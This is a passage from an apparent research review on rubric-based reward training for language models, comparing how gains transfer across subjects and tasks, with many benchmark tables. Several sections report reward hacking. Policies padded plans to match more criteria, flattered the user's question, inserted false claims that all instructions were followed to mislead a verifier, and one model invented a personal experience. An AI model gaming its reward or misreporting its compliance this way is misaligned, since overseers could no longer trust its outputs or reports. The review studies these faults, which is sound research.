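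Fine-tuning on the reference solutions made the model much worse, so exposure to the content of research papers isn't enough to produce the gain. The model copied the solutions' style and began to miss explicit requirements. The gain is also unlikely to be peculiar to Qwen, because the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on machine-learning goals from 4.9 to 18.5, and random rewards have done little for Llama models on mathematics.

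The training judge's errors also affected the policy. In the machine-learning run, the training judge's scores kept rising, but Claude's stopped keeping pace after about step 120, an early case of a problem common in longer rubric training. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have misled the training judge. Goel and colleagues therefore used the policy from step 100. The fault that the experts noticed was already present by then, with the training judge rating the plans as increasingly economical and Claude rating them as less so. The jury's grades showed the same weakness in the medical and arXiv policies, each graded in its own field. Evidently, a shared judge can give policies the same fault in several subjects.

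The jury's scores are good evidence of transfer across subjects, because only the field changed. The policies wrote the same kind of plan under the same word limit, for a rubric of the same form with the same guidelines. Because the task stayed the same, the experiment does not show whether the training helps with other tasks. Goel and colleagues leave open whether it would help with other kinds of planning, such as planning a holiday, and they did not test the policies on exams or ordinary writing.

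It also does not show that rubrics are necessary for this kind of transfer. In *DeepInnovator*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for improving its research ideas from one draft to the next. They report that training on four quantitative fields also improved its ideas in law and biotechnology.

### PaperGym and rubrics from another team

Goel and colleagues wrote all their training and test rubrics by one method, so a policy could learn patterns specific to that method and use them to score higher in any field. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, identify one such pattern, which is that many of the criteria can be inferred from the question alone. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judge which criteria a reader could infer this way. The share was 31.3% for Goel and colleagues' machine-learning goals and 34.1% for their arXiv goals, compared with 11.9%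 for HealthBench and 19.2% for ResearchQA.

A policy can address these criteria by going through the stated requirements one at a time. This skill is useful in a research assistant and needs little knowledge of the field, which would help explain the transfer. However, a policy can't earn credit by simply repeating the goal, because vague claims fail under the guidelines.

To reduce the overlap, Wang and colleagues took each question from a paper's aims and background, and the reference answer from its methods and experiments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash drafted criteria from the question alone and from the question with the reference answer, then kept the ten most important. Only 3.7% of the final criteria could be inferred from the question. The collection covers 20,000 papers, half in computer science and a quarter each in physics and economics.

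The main training runs used only the computer-science half. The first of their two stages was self-distillation from the rubric, similar to Rezaei and colleagues' method. The second was GRPO with a reward that weighted the specific criteria at 70% and Goel and colleagues' seven guidelines at 30%. A frozen Qwen3 model judged the training responses, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded the tests.

Three of the tests came from other teams: 800 science prompts from RubricHub, Goel and colleagues' machine-learning goals, and 750 ResearchQA questions, ten from each of its 75 fields. The table shows score changes, in points, relative to the starting model.

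| Model | Training | RubricHub Science | Goel's machine-learning goals | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO only | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| | Self-distillation only | +2.5 | +1.9 | +5.5 |
| | Both | +3.1 | +3.5 | +10.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO only | +1.7 | +0.1 | +3.8 |
| | Self-distillation only | +2.1 | +2.2 | +3.8 |
| | Both | +3.2 | +3.5 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO only | +2.0 | +0.5 | +4.4 |
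| | Self-distillation only | +1.3 | +2.9 | +2.5 |
| | Both | +3.3 | +3.3 | +6.8 |

The ResearchQA gains are evidence of transfer across subjects, and to some extent across tasks, because answering its questions requires describing existing research instead of writing a plan. But ResearchQA measures coverage, and models with similar scores can differ greatly in ability. The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ResearchQA, just above the far larger Kimi K2.6 at 73.2. On Goel and colleagues' machine-learning goals, the trained model scored 23.5 and Kimi K2.6 scored 54.5. Wang and colleagues also don't break down the ResearchQA scores by field, so most of the gain could come from fields close to computer science.

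Rubric rewards alone raised scores on Goel and colleagues' goals by half a point at most, which is surprisingly little given that the training task was the same and the subject very close. Goel and colleagues' own model trained on medicine, a more distant subject, gained 4.2 points on those goals after training on rubrics written by the same method as the test. This may mean that a familiar style of rubric matters more than a familiar subject.

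The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that. Goel and colleagues trained a larger policy, with a stronger judge and without GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model. In their experiments with Qwen3-4B, the penalty lowered the score from 29.7% to 23.3%. Wang and colleagues kept a penalty, which may have limited their gains.

Wang and colleagues also compared their PaperGym data with RubricHub Science by training Qwen3-1.7B on each, using only self-distillation. For each of Goel and colleagues' 685 machine-learning test goals, a panel of language models chose the best of three plans, one from each trained model and one from the starting model. The PaperGym model won 58.1% of the time, the RubricHub model 28.2%, and the starting model 13.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to how they built their dataset. However, the PaperGym model was trained to write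 research plans in computer science, while the RubricHub model was trained on general science prompts, so the result may mostly reflect how similar each dataset was to the test.

After self-distillation, the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version in 73.6% of the panel's comparisons. After the additional GRPO stage, it won only 68.2%, although its rubric score on the same goals had risen from 6.8 to 8.4. Its win rate for novelty rose from 63.2% to 80.0%, but its win rate fell from 72.0% to 62.1% for soundness and from 71.9% to 66.3% for quality of execution. Wang and colleagues attribute the declines partly to reward hacking, in which the model wrote longer, more complicated plans to match more criteria. Goel and colleagues set a word limit, but their experts still found the trained model's plans needlessly complex.

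## Writing and empathy rubrics tested on instruction following, mathematics and code

The research-plan experiments changed the subject between training and testing but kept the task the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) changed the task too. It used rubrics for creative writing, empathy and following exact instructions to train a model called Rubicon-preview, and tested it on mathematics, science and code as well. The model's writing improved, and its reasoning scores stayed about the same on average. Two narrower training runs in the study are the most direct evidence from 2025 that rubric rewards can improve the trained task without improving others, or even while making the model worse at them.

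### The rubrics and the reward

The team, based at Ant Group and Zhejiang University in China, built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. People wrote some, language models wrote others, and the two wrote the rest together. The team designed the rubrics first and then found or wrote prompts to match them. Training used only about 5,000 prompts, drawn from a collection of more than 900,000 forum questions, exam questions and conversations. To select them, the team had the starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answer the candidate prompts. They dropped prompts on which it scored very well, because it had little left to learn from them, and prompts on which it scored very badly, because those were often faulty.

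For exact instructions, each rubric is a short Python function. One gives a point if the text is a single passage containing the word "education", so it is effectively a verifiable reward. For creativity and empathy, a judge scores the response on three broad criteria: whether it connects emotionally with the user, whether it offers real insight, and how well it is written.

Those three criteria apply to almost any prompt, as did the generic rubric that performed very badly in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment. But here the judge grades on a scale (1 to 5 in a similar rubric for narrative style) instead of answering yes or no. Rubicon-preview's writing gains suggest that generic criteria can work when graded this way, though its training also included prompt-specific rubrics.

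Huang and colleagues also do more than take a weighted sum of the scores. For example, a veto gives zero reward to any response that opens by praising the user's question or that praises its own answer, regardless of its other scores. They identified these two habits by studying responses with suspiciously high rewards from early runs, in which the policy had learned to exploit particular criteria. They report that the veto allowed longer and more stable training, but they don't give scores with and without it.

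Another addition, saturation, reduces the credit for further improvement on a criterion that the response already satisfies well. Suppose a judge scores three criteria from 1 to 5. In a plain sum, a response with scores of 5, 5 and 1 beats one with 3, 3 and 4, by 11 to 10. If scores above 4 earn nothing extra, the first response loses by 9 to 10. The threshold here is invented, because Huang and colleagues do not publish theirs.

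Training had two stages. The first focused on instruction following, with program checks and fixed rubrics. The second turned to creative and social tasks, with reference answers and rubrics for individual prompts.

### Gains on the open-ended tests

The team calls its seven main benchmarks open-ended, although three of them test instruction following. The table also includes DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters.

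| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting model | Rubicon-preview | Change | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | Fiction | 77.82 | 81.89 | +4.07 | 80.10 |
| WritingBench | Many kinds of writing | 75.65 | 80.11 | +4.46 | 74.08 |
| Judgemark v2 | Judging creative writing | 56.20 | 69.20 | +13.00 | 61.30 |
| EQ-Bench3 | Emotional intelligence | 73.35 | 79.55 | +6.20 | 75.60 |
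| IFEval | Exact instructions | 83.55 | 81.70 | −1.85 | 81.89 |
| Collie | Exact instructions | 35.77 | 40.27 | +4.50 | 42.69 |
| IFScale | Many instructions at once | 54.68 | 60.79 | +6.11 | 60.92 |
| **Average** | | 65.29 | 70.50 | +5.21 | 68.08 |

Judgemark accounts for more than a third of the total gain. Without it, the average gain falls to 3.9 points. The lead over DeepSeek-V3 comes entirely from the writing and emotional tests, since DeepSeek-V3 is slightly ahead on all three instruction tests.

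Most of these gains are on the kinds of task that the training covered, and for Collie the match is very close. *COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces 2,080 tasks that a program can check, such as writing a sentence of exactly 82 characters. The Python rubric that Huang and colleagues print specifies its requirements with the same building blocks (a level of text, a count and a relation) as Collie's software library (PyPI, *Official Implementation of "COLLIE"*). So the Collie gain probably reflects practice on nearly the same task. IFEval also tests exact instructions, but in other forms, and the score on it fell by ten prompts out of 541.

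The change in style may have side effects that none of these tests measure. Huang and colleagues trained one version of the model with a rubric for plain, authentic narrative. Asked when it had felt most alive, this version described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, whereas the starting model replied that it has no such experiences. The team presents the new answer as more human-like, but it is invented, and inventing experiences would be a problem if the habit carried over to factual questions.

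### Mathematics, science and code

Huang and colleagues conclude that the training preserved the model's general and reasoning ability and improved its mathematics. The mathematics and code tests are the study's best check on transfer across tasks, because the rubrics were not designed for either. LiveCodeBench, the last test in the table, consists of programming problems.

| Reasoning test | Starting model | Rubicon-preview | Change |
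|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.50 | 81.67 | +4.17 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.00 | 70.83 | +0.83 |
| MATH-500 | 94.75 | 94.55 | −0.20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.00 | 60.35 | −2.65 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 63.77 | 59.43 | −4.34 |
| **Average** | 73.80 | 73.37 | −0.43 |

The average supports the claim that training did no great harm, but not the idea that writing rubrics improve reasoning. In their discussion, Huang and colleagues single out the two AIME gains but don't mention the losses on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, one of which is larger than either gain.

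AIME has 30 questions a year, so the 2024 gain equals one and a quarter questions and the 2025 gain a quarter of a question (fractions are possible because the scores average several attempts). For a single accuracy near 80%, the standard error from the choice of 30 questions is about 7 points. Test settings also affect the scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.7% on AIME 2024 for the same starting model before any further training. This is 3.2 points above Huang and colleagues' figure for that model, a difference about three-quarters as large as their reported 2024 gain.

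The GPQA loss, about five questions out of 198, is just as doubtful. Li and colleagues, who built RubricHub, tested Rubicon-preview themselves and measured 63.6%, slightly above the score Huang and colleagues reported for the starting model. Neither of these later teams tested LiveCodeBench, so the loss in programming is unconfirmed. It is worth retesting because it is the largest change in the table.

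Huang and colleagues also tested general knowledge, reading and social understanding:

| General test | Starting model | Rubicon-preview | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 79.53 | 79.83 | +0.30 |
| IQuiz-EQ (emotional understanding) | 68.75 | 75.00 | +6.25 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 77.55 | 77.75 | +0.20 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 77.72 | 78.17 | +0.45 |
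| CoQA (questions about a text) | 79.52 | 80.70 | +1.18 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 73.64 | 75.79 | +2.15 |

The team reports averages of 78.16 and 78.85, but the means of these scores are 76.12 and 77.87, so the reported averages understate the gain. The two largest improvements are in emotional and social understanding, where training in empathy should help, while general knowledge scores hardly changed. The improvements are some evidence of transfer across formats, from writing empathetic replies to answering set questions about feelings.

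### The seesaw effect

Rubicon-preview learned from both creative and instruction-following rubrics, so its results can't show what either kind does alone. Huang and colleagues therefore trained two more policies from the same starting model, one with only creativity and empathy rubrics and the other with only instruction-following rubrics.

The creativity policy improved at open-ended responses but lost 6.0 points on Collie and 5.9 on IFEval. The instruction policy followed instructions better but lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3. Huang and colleagues call this the seesaw effect and attribute it to conflicting objectives. On tests of this size, the creativity policy's losses are too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The instruction policy's loss is less certain because it is smaller and a judge grades EQ-Bench3. Each policy also comes from a single training run.

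The team's chart covers 14 benchmarks and marks twelve changes. Nine are gains and only these three are losses, though some of the gains are on the trained tasks.

Instruction following may have declined because the creativity rubrics did not reward literal obedience. This explanation is simpler than a conflict between creativity and obedience, since a story can be original and still have exactly four paragraphs. It fits the results of other experiments better. IFEval scores also fell after ConRub-Med's training on medical rubrics, and after Cheng and colleagues' training on mathematics, which used no rubrics. Reinforcement learning may weaken instruction following unless the reward encourages it. A control run in which Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on mathematics alone would help to separate the two explanations.

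Developers can fix neglect by adding the missing checks to the reward, but a true conflict would force them to choose between the skills or find a compromise.

### Training in stages

Huang and colleagues found that training on different kinds of task together often reduced overall performance, so they used a two-stage schedule that taught exact instructions first and creative tasks afterwards. The staged policy gained 4.5 points on Collie, where the creativity policy had lost 6.0, and 6.2 points on EQ-Bench3, where the instruction policy had lost 2.2. Its IFEval score still fell, but by 1.85 points instead of 5.9.

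It is less clear that the staging caused the improvement. The staged policy learned from both kinds of rubric, and that alone could explain why it beat each specialist where that specialist was weak. A fair test would compare it with a policy trained on the same prompts mixed together. Huang and colleagues describe such mixed training as worse but give no scores for it, and they didn't try the stages in reverse order. They call the schedule a pragmatic measure, not a definitive solution.

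A later method keeps the old criteria when it adds new ones. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on short fiction and added one criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With five criteria, the newest has a weight of 0.5 and each of the others has 0.125, so plot still counts toward the reward while the policy is learning to write dialogue.

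Trade-offs also appeared within a single task. When Motwani and colleagues trained policies on one criterion each, such as plot coherence, scores on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but the overall quality of the stories peaked near step 100 and then declined. The full method was still improving after 1,000 steps, and human annotators preferred its stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. The order of the criteria seems to matter less than one might expect, since three other orderings did at least as well on one of the fiction benchmarks. But Motwani and colleagues tested the fiction policies only on fiction, so it is unknown whether their method would have preserved performance on IFEval or programming.

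Another way to avoid the problem is to train a separate policy for each domain, as Li and colleagues did with RubricHub. This keeps training in one domain from undoing training in another. But it leaves the developer with five models, and it is hard to tell from the scores what each model lost outside its own domain.

### A re-test by a rival team

In May 2026, Weng and colleagues at Fudan University and China Telecom tested the released Rubicon-preview while presenting a rival method, which they had used to train the same starting model. The table gives averages over three evaluation runs. IFBench is a harder test of following exact instructions. GPT-4.1 judged the last three benchmarks.

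| Benchmark | Starting model | Rubicon-preview | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 85.4 | 82.7 (−2.7) | 87.5 (+2.1) |
| IFBench | 35.9 | 33.7 (−2.2) | 39.3 (+3.4) |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 30.6 | 39.2 (+8.6) | 38.5 (+7.9) |
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.3 | 82.1 (+4.8) | 82.6 (+5.3) |
| WritingBench | 74.4 | 77.7 (+3.3) | 79.2 (+4.8) |
| **Average** | 60.7 | 63.1 (+2.4) | 65.4 (+4.7) |

In the re-test, Rubicon-preview's writing gains are about as large as in the original study. The 8.6-point gain on Arena-Hard is new. Some of it could come from longer or more polished answers, which an earlier version of that test favoured. Weng and colleagues don't report answer lengths for this comparison.

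The re-test also confirms the weakness in exact instructions. Weng and colleagues had an interest in finding faults with Rubicon-preview, but a program scores IFEval and IFBench, which leaves little room for bias. Huang and colleagues' own results include a fall on IFEval too. Li and colleagues, who also had a competing model, obtained almost the same scores for Rubicon-preview on both tests:

| Rubicon-preview's score | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
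|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.9 | 82.7 |
| IFBench | not tested | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| WritingBench | 80.1 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 81.9 | 66.8 | 82.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | not tested | 45.0 | 39.2 |

The teams' scores for the same model agree to within about a point on the program-scored tests but differ by up to 15 points on the judged ones. A judged score therefore means little outside the study that produced it. Comparing a model with its starting model under the same conditions is much more trustworthy, but Li and colleagues report no such comparison for Rubicon-preview.

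### Rubrics, an overall score and code checks

The rival method combines three scores, each between 0 and 1. GPT-5 writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and a judge decides whether the response meets each criterion fully, partly or not at all. The weighted average is the rubric score $s_r$. The same judge also rates the whole response, which gives $s_g$. If the prompt contains requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, $s_c$ is the share of them that the response passes. The reward for such a prompt is

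$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

For a prompt with nothing to check, $s_c$ is omitted and the denominator becomes $1+\alpha$. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 by step 800, so passing the checks counts for more as training goes on. Suppose a response scores 0.8 on its rubric and 0.9 overall but passes only one of two checks. At the start of training its reward is 0.73, and passing the other check would add 0.17. By step 800, passing it would add 0.25.

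Weng and colleagues trained on about 13,000 prompts: 5,000 with exact instructions, 5,000 writing tasks and 3,000 requests for help with decisions. Training on all three kinds in the same run improved the model on all five benchmarks, and it did the same for three other starting models. So mixing writing with exact instructions doesn't have to improve one at the expense of the other, which counts against a basic conflict between them. This doesn't show that training in stages is worse, however. Weng and colleagues stress that their comparison with Rubicon-preview is not controlled, since the data, rewards and training settings all differ.

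Their controlled experiment used a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and changed only the reward:

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Learned reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

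Training with the rubric scores 4.7 points higher on WritingBench than training with an overall rating from the same judge, but the two are level on IFEval. Training with an existing learned reward model, which uses no rubric, does slightly better on writing than the rubric, but IFEval falls by a point. Rubicon-preview shows a similar pattern, so rubric rewards are not the only rewards that can improve writing while weakening instruction following.

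The code checks add 3.5 points on IFEval, probably because judges are unreliable about exact requirements. Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts on which 16 sampled responses differed in how many requirements they met, and scored each group ten times. The top-ranked response met every checkable requirement 48.0% of the time without code checks and 69.5% of the time with them. A policy trained on the judge's scores alone would often have learned from responses that broke the instructions.

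Most of the hybrid reward's gains are on kinds of task that its training prompts covered, so they are better evidence of how to avoid losses than of how to achieve transfer. (Other teams have also raised instruction-following scores with checklists for general requests.) The exceptions are on a few reasoning tests, because the training mix had no prompts chosen for mathematics or science. Qwen3-30B-A3B barely changed, gaining 0.6 points on AIME 2024 and losing 0.7 on GPQA-Diamond. GLM-4.7-Flash, another open model, gained 2.6 points on AIME 2024 and 7.1 on GPQA-Diamond, the latter equal to about 14 questions.

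The GLM result is the strongest sign in these experiments that training on writing and instruction following can help with science questions. But the same reward and prompts did not raise Qwen's GPQA score, and GLM started 11 points lower on that test, so it had more room to improve. Weng and colleagues trained GLM only with the full hybrid reward. A run with the learned reward model on the same prompts would show whether the gain depended on rubrics.

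## General-request checklists tested on other instruction benchmarks and on medicine

Training on rubrics for general requests usually improves scores on other tests of general requests, but there is little evidence so far that it transfers more widely than training on medical rubrics. In the one experiment here that also tested these policies on medicine, they gained only two to three points. Training on general requests might transfer more widely because their rubrics mostly check whether the response does what the user wanted, while a medical rubric lists scans and doses.

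### From a request to a preference pair

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, generated checklists for 130,000 requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. In their preferred method, four Qwen models of different sizes first answer each request. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then lists the ways a response could fail and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. A simpler alternative is to have a model restate each request as yes-or-no questions.

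Every checklist also includes a fixed item, with full weight, that requires a direct answer in a suitable tone, without irrelevant material. Viswanathan and colleagues added it because policies in early runs sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of answering.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each request. The 72-billion-parameter judge scores each response on every checklist item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 attempts. If a short program can check an item exactly, its result (0 or 100) is averaged with the judge's score. In one case, the response to a request for a Spanish translation was a jumble of fragments in several languages, and the judge gave it 100 when asked for an overall rating but 0 when using the checklist.

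The weighted average decides which response is better. Training uses only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, and minimises the loss for DPO, which favours the better response in each pair:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the better response, $y_l$ the worse one, $\pi_{ref}$ the starting model, $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $\beta$ a constant.

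This method is preference tuning, not GRPO. The starting model generates all the responses before training begins, and the loss depends on which response scored higher but not by how much. The results are therefore evidence about what a model can learn from checklists, but only indirect evidence about rubric rewards in GRPO.

### Gains on five tests of the same kind

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained policies on the same requests using other ways to choose the better response. Two of these used the learned reward models Skywork and ArmoRM. Another, "Four fixed qualities", averages separate ratings for instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, so it works much like a generic rubric.

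| Method of choosing | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Four fixed qualities | 69.1 | 80.0 | doubtful | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Overall rating | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |

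InFoBench measures the share of a request's requirements that a response meets, and FollowBench measures how often a response meets all of them. AlpacaEval measures the win rate against a fixed GPT-4 model on general requests. The scores in the last two columns control for length or style. The paper reports the doubtful entry as 72.6, but three of the five scores it is based on are identical to those for the overall rating.

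Checklists were the only method that improved the model on all five benchmarks. On IFEval, however, the gain was only 0.1 points under the strict count shown here, which is less than one prompt is worth. It was 2.3 points under a looser count that tidies each response before checking it. Skywork did better than the checklists on the two tests of general requests.

The gains also depended on the starting model. When Viswanathan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, checklist training raised the FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but fine-tuning on WildChat's own replies reached 55.8. The style-controlled Arena-Hard score fell from 24.1 to 21.6.

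On FollowBench, the instruction-tuned policy improved most on constraints that narrow the content of an answer, such as a request to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. Its score on these rose from 60.0 to 66.4, but with Skywork it fell to 52.8. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists teach a model to attend to the whole request, which would be useful in any subject. But all five benchmarks test general requests, so the gains show transfer only to benchmarks of the same kind. The study did not test the policies on exams, mathematics or a specialised subject.

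### A trained verifier and its limits

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta put more work into the judge, fine-tuning the company's Llama 4 Maverick model to apply rubrics as human experts do. They first trained it to imitate experts' verdicts and reasons on about 5,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, rewarding the model for the share of criteria on which it agreed with the experts.

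On new examples, its F1 score for agreement with experts rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.) OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723.

The policy was also Llama 4 Maverick. It trained on human-written prompts, with rubrics from another fine-tuned copy of the model. A response earned a reward of 1 if the verifier passed it on every criterion, and 0 otherwise.

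| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, complex single requests | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvancedIF, instructions from earlier in a conversation | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The average gain on AdvancedIF was 6.7 points, or about 3.8 standard errors if we treat the scores before and after training as independent. The grader was o3-mini, not the verifier used in training. But He and colleagues built AdvancedIF themselves, and one company, Surge, supplied the prompts for both the benchmark and the training. On MultiChallenge, which another team built, the gain was about eight of 273 conversations and could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore offers little evidence of transfer even to other instruction benchmarks.

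The all-or-nothing reward also suits AdvancedIF, which gives credit only to responses that meet every criterion. The average score was 58.1 with this reward and 53.6 with a reward equal to the share of criteria met. He et al. report an average of 55.7 for a mixture of the two rewards, but its three category scores average 52.8, so the mixture may have scored lowest.

In early runs, the policy learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the verifier. He and colleagues therefore added two criteria to every rubric. One requires that the response contain no artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other that it not break off at the end. Like the fixed item on Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists, these criteria cover faults that a list of the user's requirements would miss.

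He and colleagues say adding the two criteria fully solved the problem, but they give examples rather than scores as evidence. In one example, a teacher asks for number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the criteria, the policy follows each joke with a note that it meets the requirements, then revises the set and repeats it, whereas with them it writes five jokes and stops.

Another example compares policies trained with different judges. A user asks for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation marks and no capitalised "dragon" in the first paragraph. The policy trained with ordinary Maverick as its judge counts its exclamation marks in the response and keeps rewriting the invitation. The policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier writes one clean invitation, but it uses ten exclamation marks and capitalises "dragon" in the first paragraph. A reliable verifier would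 have given this response zero, so the training seems to have stopped the rambling without ensuring that the policy follows exact instructions.

### From WildChat to health conversations

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested its policies in a specialised subject, which neither of the other two studies did. Its method builds a rubric for each prompt one criterion at a time and tests each proposed criterion on two pairs of responses. For the first pair, a model writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits it to violate the criterion. For the second, the model writes the best response it can that violates the criterion, then edits it to meet the criterion. The method keeps the criterion only if a judge prefers the response that meets it in both pairs.

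For example, if a question asks which of four numbers is prime, the method rejects a criterion that requires the response to check the options in two separate steps, because a good one-step explanation is just as useful.

Yang and colleagues trained three Qwen models with GRPO on about 2,000 WildChat requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. GPT-4.1 then graded the models on HealthBench-Hard using the physicians' criteria. The table gives scores before and after training.

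| HealthBench-Hard axis | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.6 → 21.0 | 22.4 → 22.9 | 33.8 → 34.1 |
| Communication quality | 46.1 → 50.0 | 51.1 → 55.8 | 54.5 → 57.3 |
| Completeness | 10.4 → 14.0 | 13.9 → 19.3 | 23.4 → 26.7 |
| Context awareness | 13.0 → 14.1 | 15.7 → 17.0 | 20.4 → 21.9 |
| Instruction following | 36.4 → 38.6 | 42.0 → 44.3 | 46.6 → 48.6 |
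| **Average** | 25.1 → 27.5 | 29.0 → 31.8 | 35.7 → 37.7 |

These averages cannot be compared with the HealthBench-Hard scores in other studies, because Yang and colleagues set any negative axis score in a conversation to zero and weighted the five axes equally.

Every model improved on every axis. Completeness and communication quality improved most, while accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 1.4 points. The models seem to have learned to cover more and explain it better, without learning much medicine. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, by contrast, training on medical consultations made communication worse.

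To test whether the new method of writing rubrics mattered, Yang and colleagues also trained policies with rubrics from four other methods. The table shows each method's gain in average score over the starting model.

| Source of the rubrics | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single direct request to a model | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| TICK (checklist written in one pass) | +0.5 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
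| RocketEval (checklist written in one pass) | +1.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| ChaseTail (refined by comparing strong responses) | +1.8 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| Rubrics on Trial | +2.4 | +2.8 | +2.0 |

The new method leads the best alternative by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 points. Leads that small could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that it transfers better than that alternative. The transfer itself looks more reliable, since 14 of the 15 policies beat their starting models and completeness rose in all 15. But every policy trained with a rubric reward, so it is unclear whether the gains required rubrics.

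Longer answers may account for some of the gains. The 7-billion-parameter policy gained 19.3 points on AlpacaEval, but only 9.5 after a correction for length. The HealthBench-Hard scores have no such correction. Length is a less likely explanation for Qwen3-4B, whose AlpacaEval gain was 3.8 points with the correction and 3.5 without it.

This is transfer across subjects, though not to a completely new one, because WildChat's requests cover many topics and probably include some health questions. The transfer is also weak. Yang and colleagues' gains were two to three points, whereas in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, training a similar 4-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 medical consultations raised its HealthBench-Hard score by 20.5 points. The two studies scored the test differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

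ConRub-Med's mostly medical training also raised scores on WritingBench and GPQA-Diamond, though not on IFEval, so these results don't show that training on general requests transfers more broadly than training on medical prompts. A fair comparison would train one copy of a model on general prompts and another on an equal number of medical prompts, then give both the same tests.

### One shared rubric or one for each prompt

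If policies mainly learn general habits, a separate rubric for each prompt may not be necessary. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares using a shared rubric for all the prompts in a domain with using a separate rubric for each prompt. In both versions, the system revises the rubrics during training, using a record of the policy's faults and earlier rubric changes to decide what to change next.

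The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training judge was GPT-OSS-120B. The last column shows results for policies trained with an overall rating from the same judge, which was given the general goal of the training but no rubric.

| Training domain | Test | Starting model | Shared rubric | Prompt-specific rubrics | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 35.0 | 41.1 | 41.6 | 38.2 |
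| Medicine | HealthBench | 22.7 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 32.6 |
| Instructions | IFEval | 77.3 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 79.9 |
| Instructions | InFoBench | 78.1 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 83.6 |
| Instructions | IFBench | 28.2 | 36.4 | 37.2 | 33.5 |
| Writing | WritingBench | 45.2 | 60.4 | 59.8 | 54.6 |
| Writing | Creative Writing v3 | 37.4 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 40.0 |

The shared rubric produced at least 88% of the gain from prompt-specific rubrics on every test. The two never differed by more than 0.8 points, and most differences were no larger than the variation between repeated evaluations of one policy. An overall rating without a rubric produced 48% to 74% of the prompt-specific gain, which means much of the improvement did not require a rubric.

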